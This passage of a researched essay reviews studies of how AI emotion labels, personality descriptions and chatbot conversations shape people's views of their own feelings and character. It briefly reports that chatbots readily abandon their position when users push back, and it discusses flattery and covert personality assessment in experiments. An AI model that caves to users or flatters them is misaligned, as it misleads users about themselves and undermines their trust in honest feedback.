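Valins's tapes and EmotionCheck are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use similar methods with better controls. In 17 of the 25 studies that Sun and colleagues reviewed, the feedback was neither real nor live. *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback* (Kim, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) compared real signals with sham ones. At MIT, the researchers recruited 30 people to watch frightening and funny film clips while wearing a Fitbit, and technical problems left 26 people's data to analyze. Each person watched some clips with vibrations matching their own heartbeat, some with vibrations matching a stranger's recorded heartbeat, and some with no vibration.

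The type of feedback made no significant difference to how much the frightening clips disturbed people, how many emotion words they used, or how accurately they could count their own heartbeats. Their counts were off by about 60% on average in all three conditions. The researchers also looked for effects among people with particular traits. Those who said they often calm themselves by attending to their bodies seemed less disturbed with their own heartbeat than with the stranger's. This result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

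With only 26 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Ten participants still described the vibrations as grounding or supportive. As with AI comments on students' work, people can value feedback that has no measurable benefit.

Patchitt and colleagues had 41 adults rate the emotions in photographs of faces while a vibrating device on their right hand gave them a false pulse 20% faster or slower than their real one, or no pulse. Averaged over the whole experiment, the false pulses made no difference to the ratings. But over each 20-second stretch of faces, a fast pulse gradually made angry and frightened faces seem more intense, and a slow pulse made angry, frightened and happy faces seem less intense. The researchers looked for this pattern after finding no average effect, and it explained at most 5% of the variation in ratings. Participants' real heart rates didn't follow the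 false pulses, so changes in heart rate can't explain the result.

These experiments suggest that simply feeling a real or false pulse has a weaker and less reliable effect than the early studies implied. Unlike Hollis and colleagues, none of them tested a system that names the emotion.

### How well systems infer feelings

The harm a label can do depends partly on how often it is wrong. In a workplace study by Kaur and colleagues, software that reads emotions from faces agreed with people's own reports less than 60% of the time (cited in Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues, 2024, *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*).

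A figure like this is hard to interpret without knowing how common each emotion was. If office workers feel calm 60% of the time, a program that always guesses "calm" will agree with them 60% of the time. A made-up example shows what it could mean for Ruth. Suppose she is anxious on 20 evenings out of 100, and her assistant is right 60% of the time whether she is anxious or calm. It will correctly call her anxious on 12 evenings and wrongly call her anxious on 32:

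12 / (12 + 32) ≈ 27%

When the system tells her she is anxious, it will therefore be wrong almost three times out of four. If she believes it, she will think she is anxious more than twice as often as she is.

Errors also follow patterns. Howell and colleagues report that some systems recognize joy and surprise better than anger, fear and sadness, and that software can mistake a yawn for surprise. In one audit, a system rated Black people's faces as angrier than white people's. Grill and Andalibi cite research in which programs that rate the intensity of emotion in text also gave different scores depending on the gender or race a sentence suggested. Partly because of such doubts, the European Union bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

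Howell and colleagues asked people to test one of these systems on themselves for about a week. Participants photographed their faces and wrote down how they felt before seeing how the software had classified the photo, so that classification could not influence what they wrote. They noticed that the software repeatedly misread them in the same ways.

Newer AI models can probably recognize expressions better than the systems in these studies, but recognizing an expression isn't enough to know what someone feels. Barrett has said that companies can detect a scowl, but that this is different from detecting anger. People scowl when they concentrate, and some smile when they are upset. Data from voices and wearables have the same problem, since a cold can make a voice sound strained and running for a bus raises the pulse. A stress score based on heart rate is an estimate of arousal, labeled as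 an emotion. Ruth's assistant combines several sources, which helps, but if her short messages and her late nights both come from talking to her sister, they aren't independent evidence of anxiety.

### How a biased AI can change people's judgments

A system that leans slightly toward one emotion could gradually change how people judge feelings. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the emotion experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

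The researchers then trained an AI model on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When it could find no reliable pattern in the faces, it improved its guesses by favoring the more common answer. After training on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" for every group. When the researchers trained it on labels that were correct apart from a 3% bias toward "more sad", it reproduced that bias without exaggerating it.

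Next, new participants judged 300 groups of faces. After each answer they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. When the two differed, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers also changed. They had called 49.9% of the groups sad before working with the AI, and this rose to 56.3% while they worked with it and 61.4% in the final block. They had apparently learned its bias and applied it before seeing its answer.

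People who worked with other humans' answers didn't become more biased. Participants' bias grew less when they thought the AI's answers came from a person than when they knew the answers came from an AI. So the effect came partly from how people regarded the AI and partly from the AI's bias being stronger and more consistent than humans' bias. Participants often didn't realize how much the AI had influenced them. An accurate AI, however, improved people's judgments.

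All these judgments concerned strangers' faces. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* also found that biased AI estimates of emotion altered people's impressions of others. People judging their own mood can draw on their own sensations and have far more than half a second to decide. This should make them harder to influence, except perhaps when they aren't sure what they feel. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that after months of hearing about her anxiety, Ruth would call what she feels anxiety before the assistant said anything, though nobody has shown this effect on people's judgments of their own feelings.

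Emotion products may exaggerate bias in the same way the AI did. People label their feelings inconsistently, so a model that learns from those labels may also favor the common ones. If most users who write late at night say they are stressed, the model may describe a contented night owl as stressed.

### When AI rewrites a feeling in the user's own voice

A chatbot can also write as if it were the user. In cognitive reframing, a therapy technique, people replace a harsh thought, such as "I'm a failure", with a more balanced one. *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that does this automatically. In the summer of 2024, 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each account, still using "I", and the participants rated both versions, edited the new one and discussed it in interviews.

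| Measure | Average change after reading the AI's version | Most common reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings (1 to 5) | −0.61 | 61% went down |
| Intensity of emotion (1 to 10) | −1.39 | 75% went down |
| Text fits who I am now (1 to 5) | −1.29 | 68% went down |
| Text fits who I want to be (1 to 5) | +0.61 | 54% went up |
| Text feels like my own (1 to 5) | −1.93 | 79% went down |

The rewriting seems to have made people feel better while describing them less well. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the relief may have come from writing about the problem or from a few minutes passing. Participants also felt the text was less their own, which is unsurprising because a computer had rewritten it. That the text fitted their current selves less well is more informative, because someone else's words can still describe a person accurately.

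In the interviews, some participants said the program had helped them understand themselves. One had never thought about the benefits of a past relationship until the word "beneficial" appeared in her account. Another was struck by the program's use of "often", which captured a gray area. In such cases, it can be hard to tell whether the word described a feeling the person already had or suggested a new one. Participants could at least compare the new wording with what they had just written, which isn't possible with an emotion label shown on its own.

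Others felt misrepresented. One woman complained that the AI had smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep" and turned her worry into a story with a happy ending. Another participant objected to being described as committed to embracing their identity, because they didn't feel that certain. A third said the excessive optimism made their dark side seem darker.

Some people found the ideas easier to accept when they were phrased with "I", and one man said he felt less judged because he seemed to be hearing his own thoughts. Others found the "I" intrusive, and one asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Several said they would accept the same suggestion more easily from a separate voice that addressed them as "you".

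Yang and colleagues' participants could reject sentences, and the researchers asked them to explain their choices. Someone who uses such a program alone might read the new version once and save it. If they reread their journal a year later, they may mistake the AI's account for what they felt at the time.

### Who has the final word about a feeling

Philosophers call the special weight that people's statements about their own minds usually carry "first-person authority". If Ruth sincerely says she feels calm and her AI assistant labels her as anxious, someone who accepts this authority will normally believe Ruth. One reason is that a present feeling is something she experiences. It makes little sense to tell someone that they are in pain but don't feel it, and many philosophers think other feelings are similar.

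Another reason is that some tests of emotion-recognition systems, including the one in the workplace study, use people's own reports as the standard, so every disagreement counts as the system's error. A high score on such a test would show that the system usually predicts what people say they feel, but not that it is right when it disagrees with them. To show that, researchers would need further evidence, such as what people later do.

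Inferring people's emotions also raises moral concerns. Grill and Andalibi interviewed social media users about software that infers emotions from what people post. Some doubted that any technology could detect inner feelings, while others assumed that AI must be accurate. Many were uncomfortable even with accurate inferences, and some saw them as a threat to their agency. Some wanted more transparency so that they could contest a system's inferences about them. They would have little basis for doing so if those inferences counted for more than their own accounts of what they feel.

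Critics of first-person authority reply that people often misread themselves. Someone may shout that they aren't angry, and a friend may notice a person's jealousy long before that person admits it. Some people have alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing their emotions, which Kim and colleagues say often accompanies trouble perceiving bodily signals. Even ordinary people's sense of their bodies depends partly on what they believe. In *Effects of the Presentation of False Heart-Rate Feedback* (1999), men given slow heart-rate feedback later counted their heartbeats less accurately than men given fast feedback or none, although another heartbeat test showed no difference. An assistant with a year of records could also detect a pattern that Ruth has forgotten.

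Defenders of first-person authority can concede that people are often wrong about why they feel something, how they felt last month or how often they feel it. They also have to accept that a report is less trustworthy if someone has just suggested the answer, as in Hollis and colleagues' experiment. Critics can concede that a pulse or a facial expression is not evidence of a feeling until researchers have linked it to what people say and do. They also have no good evidence that today's systems know users' feelings better than users do. When Vazire compared people's judgments of themselves with those of friends and strangers, people were the best judges of their own anxiety-related traits.

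The remaining dispute depends partly on the theory of emotion. If basic emotions have their own fixed signs in the body, a good enough sensor could in principle detect fear that Ruth sincerely denies. If Barrett is right, the body alone doesn't determine which emotion Ruth has, because it also depends on how she interprets her sensations. But this also gives the assistant more influence, because its label could help produce the anxiety it reports.

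For now, the evidence favors believing people about what they feel at the moment and using records mainly to question their beliefs about patterns and causes. The remark about Sunday evenings involves both. Ruth is the better judge of whether she is uneasy tonight, but her records might show that her uneasy evenings tend to come before early meetings, which she may not have noticed. They wouldn't prove that the meetings cause the unease. Her own account is a better check on the assistant's inference if it asks how she feels before offering its view, because afterward she may only be repeating what it told her.

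## Why people accept AI descriptions of their character

Suppose an AI assistant tells Ruth, "You are a worrier." She can compare a remark about tonight with how she feels tonight, but a remark about her character covers years, so she has to search her memory to check it. She will easily remember worrying before her driving test and her last job interview, as most people would. She is less likely to think of the hundreds of evenings when she didn't worry.

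### One description for a whole class

In 1948 the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and promised each a description based on the results. A week later, every student received the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. They included "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you" and a remark about being outgoing at some times and reserved at others. Before learning that they all had the same text, the students rated how well it described them from 0 to 5. The average was 4.26, and only one student rated the test itself below 4. Forer published the demonstration in 1949 as *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*.

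Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. It is the tendency to accept vague descriptions that fit most people as accurate accounts of oneself. The students reasonably agreed with the statements, since most people do want others to like them, but they mistakenly thought the results were specific to them.

Later experiments found that the effect is stronger when people think a description is about them personally and when it is flattering. In 1974 C. R. Snyder gave people identical horoscopes, and they judged the text more accurate when they thought it was based on their own date of birth than when they thought it applied to people in general. Halperin and colleagues found in 1976 that people accepted favorable descriptions whoever wrote them, but accepted unfavorable ones more readily from a high-status source.

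An AI assistant can meet all three conditions because it is usually complimentary, has the user's own records and seems impartial. Some people already defer to systems that label their emotions. Language models can also predict fairly well what fits most people. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reported in August 2026 that the model could predict the overall pattern of a group's answers before anyone had responded. This ability would help a model write statements that almost anyone would accept, even without information about the reader.

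### How much agreement proves

Suppose the assistant tells Ruth, "You sometimes doubt decisions after you have made them." Imagine that 85% of people would say this fits them. If the assistant really did write the statement for Ruth, using her records, she is slightly more likely to agree, say 90%. The likelihood ratio compares these two probabilities and shows how strongly her agreement supports the idea that the statement was tailored to her:

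0.90 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06

A ratio of 1 would mean that her agreement was no evidence either way. If Ruth first thought the statement was equally likely to be tailored or generic, agreeing with it should raise her estimate that it was tailored from 50% to about 51%.

Now suppose the assistant tells her, "You answer strangers within the hour but leave close friends waiting for days." If this fits only 10% of people, and again 90% of those it was really written for would agree, the ratio is much higher:

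0.90 / 0.10 = 9

Her agreement should now raise her estimate from 50% to 90%.

A long list of vague statements provides little evidence. If Ruth agreed with 13 of them, the number Forer used, and each was independent evidence, her estimate should rise only to about 68%. Two specific statements would raise it to about 99%. In practice the vague list is even weaker evidence, because someone who accepts one such statement will probably accept the next. If being told that a text is personal makes readers more willing to agree with it, their agreement is also weaker evidence that it is personal.

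Specific statements are riskier for the company that makes the assistant. If the statement about close friends is a guess, 90% of users will notice that it is wrong, while only 15% would object to the statement about decisions. A company that judges its assistant by how often users agree with it therefore has a reason to prefer vague descriptions.

### Belief in made-up predictions

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, tested whether people would believe baseless AI predictions about themselves. Their 238 participants answered questions about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. They then read fictitious predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, from astrology and from personality psychology. The researchers randomly gave half the participants favorable predictions and the other half unfavorable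 ones.

Participants rated each prediction on seven-point scales. Favorable AI predictions scored about 5.1 for validity in the researchers' statistical model. Predictions from personality psychology scored about the same, and those from astrology scored 0.66 points lower. Participants rated the AI predictions slightly higher for personalization than for validity, but 0.63 points lower for usefulness and 0.91 points lower for reliability.

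Participants rated unfavorable predictions 1.19 points lower for validity than favorable ones, which puts the AI's unfavorable predictions at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the fictitious predictions convincing, but this seems to apply mainly to the favorable ones. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis that includes the same research, participants also found favorable predictions more personalized, reliable and useful. Those who doubted the unfavorable predictions weren't necessarily thinking more carefully, since the favorable ones were just as baseless.

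People who believed the astrology and personality predictions also tended to believe the AI's. People who believed in the paranormal or had a positive attitude toward AI found the AI predictions more valid, by roughly 0.4 points for each standard deviation in either measure. People interested in investing also found the predictions more believable, while conscientious people found them less so.

Analytical thinking did not seem to make people more skeptical of the AI predictions. The researchers measured it with reasoning puzzles and questions about how much people enjoy thinking, and found no significant relationship with how valid the predictions seemed. The estimate leaned slightly toward more belief among analytical people.

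Belief in AI and belief in astrology may be linked only because some people give high ratings to almost everything, including all three sources. The experiment also included no genuine predictions, so it can't show whether people would have trusted those more than the made-up ones.

### How well AI infers traits

People might accept an AI's description of them even if it were worthless, but real descriptions may still contain useful information. Most researchers test whether they do using the Big Five, which are broad personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions).

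Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained the language model RoBERTa to sort the users into three groups on each personality trait, and it did better than chance in several cases. For extraversion, conversations about relationships and personal reflection improved accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline. If guessing were right a third of the time, that improvement would bring accuracy to only 48%.

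*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a RoBERTa model predicted personality traits from users' chat histories with at most 61% accuracy. The model was best at predicting agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and was more accurate with longer chat histories. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so newer models could probably infer more from the same conversations.

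A chatbot can learn more about a user if it asks the right questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot. Depending on the group, they instructed the chatbot to assess the user's personality without saying so, to get to know the user, or simply to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then estimated each person's traits from the conversation, and the researchers compared its estimates with a questionnaire the person filled in afterward.

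The last column of the table uses the correlations to estimate how often the AI would rank two randomly chosen users in the same order on a trait as their own answers did, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation with self-ratings | Pairs of users in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Assess personality | 0.44 | 65% |
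| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 54% |

An ordinary assistant learned very little about people's character from 15 messages, though it might learn more from years of messages. Users found a chatbot that secretly assessed them about as pleasant and natural to talk to as one that was only getting to know them, so they may not notice when a chatbot is assessing them.

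People's unguarded thoughts seem to be more informative. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models, none specially trained for the task, score personality traits from transcripts of people saying whatever came to mind or keeping daily video diaries. The scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as, or better than, ratings by friends and family typically do. Averaging the scores of all the models worked best. The scores also predicted some daily behaviors and mental health outcomes.

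The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a press release about this research, first suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends, but later states that the study didn't test AI against their judgments. The comparison therefore relies on figures from other studies, with other participants. Results may also depend on the task. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that models without special training agreed least with self-ratings, and that customized ones did better.

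### Why matching a questionnaire isn't knowing someone better

These studies, like some tests of emotion recognition, mainly measure how closely the AI's ratings match what people say about themselves, so they can't show that the AI knows people better than they know themselves. If someone underrates their own conscientiousness and the AI rates it correctly, the AI's score gets worse.

AI judgments of personality are usually tested by how closely they correlate with people's self-ratings, so a higher correlation can mean that the AI is better at reproducing people's errors about themselves. Suppose true conscientiousness could be measured, and that it correlated 0.7 with self-ratings. An AI whose estimates matched everyone's true level would score 0.7 on this test, while an AI that copied the self-ratings, mistakes included, would score 1.

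A correlation is also unaffected by errors that shift everyone's score equally. If an AI rated all its users one point too neurotic, the correlation would stay the same, but each of them would read that they were more anxious than they are. Peters and colleagues found a bias of this kind in GPT-4, which tended to underestimate people's traits.

To show that an AI's description of someone is more accurate than the person's own, researchers would need a standard independent of both, such as the behavior Vazire measured in the laboratory. If Ruth and her assistant disagreed about how organized she is, each could predict how many deadlines she will miss this year. The AI's predictions would have to be more accurate than people's own across many such cases. Wright and colleagues' results on behavior and mental health are a step toward such evidence, but according to the university's press release,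 researchers don't yet know whether AI could outperform self-reports at predicting major outcomes in relationships, education, health or careers.

People's sense that a description of them is accurate is not an independent standard either. In Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 33 people had 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and then filled in a standard questionnaire. Personality scores from the conversations and the questionnaire correlated at between 0.38 and 0.58, depending on the trait. Participants then rated the accuracy of both results at about 4 out of 5 on average for every trait, even agreeableness and extraversion, where the two methods gave significantly different average scores.

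If the two results differed, they can't both have been right, so some people must have accepted a score that was too high or too low. With only 33 participants, the study might have missed a modest preference for one method. But it suggests that people can't easily tell a somewhat wrong personality score from a better one. Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge that checking personality tests against self-reports is circular.

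### What ChatGPT remembers about people

AI assistants in everyday products rely on whatever they have stored about a user to describe that person's character. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 65 users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it.

ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without a clear request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that were phrased differently. About half the memories (52%) contained psychological information. Most of this concerned what people wanted, while only 14% of the psychological memories recorded emotions. One example is a memory about a user's fear of failing when making major career decisions.

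On average, 84% of the words in a ChatGPT memory also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. The paper reports this as 84% of memories being grounded in what users wrote, but word overlap is a poor test of accuracy. "Ruth hates her job" and "Ruth hates her sister's job" share most of their words but mean different things. Because earlier memories count too, a mistake ChatGPT has already stored can make a later one look well supported.

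In a more informative test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. Some memories may have received low ratings only because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Users had about 32 memories on average, so about three per user were rated as weakly supported or unsupported.

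These results concern how accurately ChatGPT's notes reflect what users said, not how well they describe the users. If Ruth complains about her job on one bad day, ChatGPT can record the complaint correctly and still give a misleading picture of how she feels about her work. The data also come from ChatGPT's older system, which stored separate notes. Its newer summaries draw on more evidence but leave more room for interpretation.

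Memories contain plenty of material for such interpretations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of 7,051 ChatGPT memories, classified 2,899 of them as health information. Its definition was broad and included habits such as drinking coffee and sleeping too little.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that an AI had drawn from their chat histories, along with the messages behind each one. Participants were generally more curious than upset, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, often because it misrepresented them. So people don't accept everything an AI concludes about them, at least when researchers ask them to evaluate its conclusions and they can see the evidence.

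### A chatbot's account of people's values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied a description based on much more information about the person than a horoscope. Twenty people chatted over several weeks with "Day", a friendly chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it an average of 159 messages. They also completed a 57-question survey on what they consider important, such as tradition, wealth and caring for nature. An AI then answered the same survey on each person's behalf, using only the conversations.

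The AI gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Two random answers would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, and a guesser who knew which answers were popular would do better. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was highest for humility, at 0.48. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, the AI was within one point 75% of the time, but kappa was only 0.01. Most participants probably gave that value a similar rating, so the AI could come close without any information about the individual, just as a Barnum description can seem accurate because it fits most people.

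When participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own survey answers and five preferred the AI's. Some of the five had misread survey questions. One Korean participant said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle, and that the AI's more opinionated answers might be closer to what she would say if she answered again. Self-reports can be wrong too, though such errors don't show that the AI's chart was right.

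Participants were also fairly good at recognizing generic text. They read answers to questions about wealth, community and their own lives without knowing where each answer came from, and rated from 1 to 6 how much each one sounded like them. Answers based on their conversations averaged about 4.8, and answers based on randomly chosen values about 3.5. Some people gave the random answers middling ratings because they were "nice" or could fit anyone. Forer's students had seen only one description, and having several to compare may make it easier to notice a generic one.

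But a fluent explanation could still change someone's mind for a bad reason. One man had rated the importance of his country's security and stability 5 out of 6. The AI rated it 2 because the subject had never come up in his conversations. After reading this explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but the AI had no evidence for its rating, since people don't discuss everything they value with a chatbot.

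Another participant made better use of a disagreement with the AI. She had rated caring for nature a 5, and the AI rated it a 2. She decided she did care about nature a lot but wasn't doing much to help. The AI's answer led her to distinguish her values from her actions, and she could check that distinction against her own life.

At the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat this as a finding about people's impressions, not about the AI's accuracy. The participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, so other people might be harder or easier to convince.

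### "Something I may not know about myself"

In October 2024, many people were asking ChatGPT to tell them one thing they might not know about themselves, based on all their past interactions. *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (Willison, 2024) describes the reply Willison got, which praised his "consistent focus on blending efficiency with creativity" and his natural ability to create resourceful tools. He then checked what ChatGPT had stored about him and found it had based the praise on a few notes, mainly that he programmed in Python, gave talks and had worked on several open-source projects.

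Willison objected that people wrongly believed ChatGPT was reviewing all their conversations. It had access only to the current one, a few stored notes and any instructions they had written. He also objected that the answers were examples of the Barnum effect.

The first objection largely no longer applies, because ChatGPT's improved memory gives it far more to work with than a few notes. Willison had acknowledged that people who kept memory on for longer and asked more personal questions might get an answer more grounded in their personality. He recommended reading the stored memories before using the prompt, and thought even a horoscope could be a useful starting point for reflection.

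The second objection still applies, because more data doesn't guarantee a specific description. A model given a thousand of Ruth's conversations could still describe her as balancing ambition with compassion. Even an accurate summary may add little to her self-knowledge if it only repeats what she has told the chatbot, and it may leave out whatever she never discusses. One of Yun and colleagues' participants pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the AI's impression of her would be all about her job.

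Better memory helps most when the assistant uses it to count things that Ruth couldn't easily track herself. The assistant could say "You're thoughtful about decisions" to almost anyone. "In the past year you asked me about changing jobs eleven times, nine of them in the week after a performance review" would fit few other people, and Ruth can check it by looking up the conversations. She may not have noticed the pattern. Even after seeing it, she wouldn't know whether the reviews make her want to leave or just remind her to think about her career.

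The prompt is also a request for something the user doesn't already know, so a feeling of recognition is a poor way to check the answer, however much the AI remembers about them. If Ruth immediately thinks "that's so me", the answer may be something she already believed or something that fits almost everyone. A surprising answer could be a discovery or a mistake, and she would have to watch what she does over the next few months to find out which.

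## How conversations with chatbots change people's view of themselves

Suppose Ruth thinks of herself as patient, and her AI assistant remarks that her messages to colleagues are often curt. She can discuss this remark with the assistant, whereas she could only accept or ignore a bad score from a watch. She can ask for examples and explain that she had a bad week. By the end of the conversation, she may think she is less patient than she believed, or she may have gotten the assistant to retract the remark.

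### Feedback that contradicts a person's self-concept

*When and Why the Self-Concept Changes in Response to Self-Relevant Feedback* (Brotzeller, 2026) reports nine studies of how people respond to feedback that doesn't match their view of themselves. The further the feedback was from what people had believed, the more they changed their self-concept. They also changed it more when the feedback was worse than their own view than when it was better. Whether they could supposedly improve on the quality in question made no difference.

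People who read made-up AI predictions about their investing found the unfavorable ones less believable, but someone can doubt an unwelcome remark and still think a little less of themselves afterward.

People seem to change partly because they think about the feedback. In experiments, Brotzeller, Gideon Spägele and Mario Gollwitzer found that reflection leads people to change their self-concept after feedback that conflicts with it. If so, a chatbot could have more influence than a watch, because people glance at a watch's score but may spend ten minutes discussing a chatbot's remark.

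Experiments of this kind usually ask people to rate themselves before and after receiving feedback. As in the false-heartbeat studies, participants may just give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer found that demand effects contributed to the change in self-ratings under some conditions but didn't account for all of it.

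People can also keep their self-concept unchanged. Brotzeller gives the example of someone who thinks they are good at math and gets a bad test result. They may lower their opinion of their ability, doubt that the marks were added up correctly, or work toward the result they expect, for instance by studying hard. The psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if that view is unflattering.

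A chatbot can make such confirmation easy to find. If Ruth objects that she was curt only because she was busy, the assistant may agree that this explains everything. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) note that chatbots tend to reverse their position too readily when a user challenges them.

### A nine-minute chat with GPT-4o

A chatbot might also change how people see themselves without commenting on them. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people come to see themselves as more like the chatbot they are talking to. Welker and colleagues (2024) had given some reason to expect this when they found that two people's views of themselves become more alike over a single conversation.

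The 92 participants, all living in the United States, rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%. Twelve traits were favorable, such as cheerful and organized, and eight were unfavorable, such as stingy and vain. Participants then chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. The researchers randomly gave half of the participants a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. After the chat, participants rated themselves again.

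To measure the chatbot's apparent personality, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the answers. Participants' average impressions of the chatbot closely matched these ratings, with a correlation of 0.95 across the 20 traits, though it is debatable whether a language model really has a personality.

The researchers then calculated a distance between each person and the chatbot. They took the difference between the two ratings on each trait, ignored whether it was positive or negative, and added up the results. Here is how this would work with three traits and made-up ratings for Ruth, with 100% written as 1:

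| Trait | Chatbot | Ruth before | Ruth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Organized | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stingy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Distance before: 0.19 + 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.51

Distance after: 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.41

Ruth's self-ratings have moved 0.10 closer to the chatbot's. Li and colleagues call this movement alignment.

Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance over all 20 traits fell from 4.19 to 3.83 (d = 0.22), a drop of a little under two points per trait on the 100-point scale. Among people who discussed impersonal topics, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.026) but only about one point per trait.

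Li and colleagues also report a larger effect, 0.51, for all 92 participants. It isn't comparable with the 0.22 because they divided the average change by how much the changes varied, not by how much people's distances varied.

People who had longer conversations tended to align more with the chatbot (a correlation of 0.25). But people who got on well with the chatbot may have both talked longer and changed more, so this doesn't show that length caused the alignment. People who enjoyed the conversation also tended to align more. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

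Those 46 people also became more similar to one another. The researchers compared every possible pair, 1,035 in all, and found that the average distance between two people fell from 5.32 to 5.07. The drop is highly significant in their analysis, which treats the pairs as independent. But each person belongs to 45 pairs, so one unusual participant affects 45 results, and the evidence is much weaker than 1,035 pairs would suggest.

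### Whether people copied the chatbot or just felt better about themselves

GPT-4o's ratings were more favorable than participants' average self-ratings on 16 of the 20 traits. For example, it was rated more cheerful, enthusiastic and confident, and less selfish, jealous and stingy. If a pleasant conversation made people think better of themselves, their self-ratings would therefore move closer to the chatbot's ratings even if its personality had no influence on them.

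The average ratings that Li and colleagues published don't show whether people copied the chatbot's ratings or just felt better about themselves. After the conversations, self-ratings had moved toward the chatbot's on 16 of the 20 traits, and had also become more favorable on 16. The two explanations predict different changes only for the four traits on which the chatbot's rating was less favorable than people's own. On those traits, copying would make self-ratings less favorable, while feeling better would make them more favorable.

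| Trait | Chatbot | People before | People after | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 | Feeling better |
| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 | Feeling better |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | Copying |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 | Copying |

The result is a draw, and all four changes are small enough to be chance.

The researchers argue that the lack of a significant change in the impersonal group rules out some other explanations, such as people answering more consistently the second time. It doesn't rule out flattery, because a chatbot has more chances to compliment someone talking about their life than someone talking about cats. Only 13 of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the 20 traits by name, but a chatbot can praise people without using those words.

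People might have changed just as much by writing in a diary instead of talking to a chatbot. The personal topics included their proudest accomplishment, their most treasured memory and what they were most grateful for. Someone who spends nine minutes on such subjects may see themselves more favorably because of what they remember, much as students rated themselves as more religious after a questionnaire led them to recall religious acts.

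The increased similarity between people has the same problem. If everyone rates themselves as less stingy and less hot-tempered, their ratings bunch together near the bottom of the scale, whatever caused the change.

A better test would use several chatbots that are equally warm toward the user but have different personalities, perhaps one tidy and reserved and another scatterbrained and outgoing. If people copy the chatbot they talk to, users of different chatbots should change in different directions. Another group could write about the same personal topics without a chatbot. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the chatbot's personality, and that people may have aligned with a general stereotype of AI rather than with GPT-4o.

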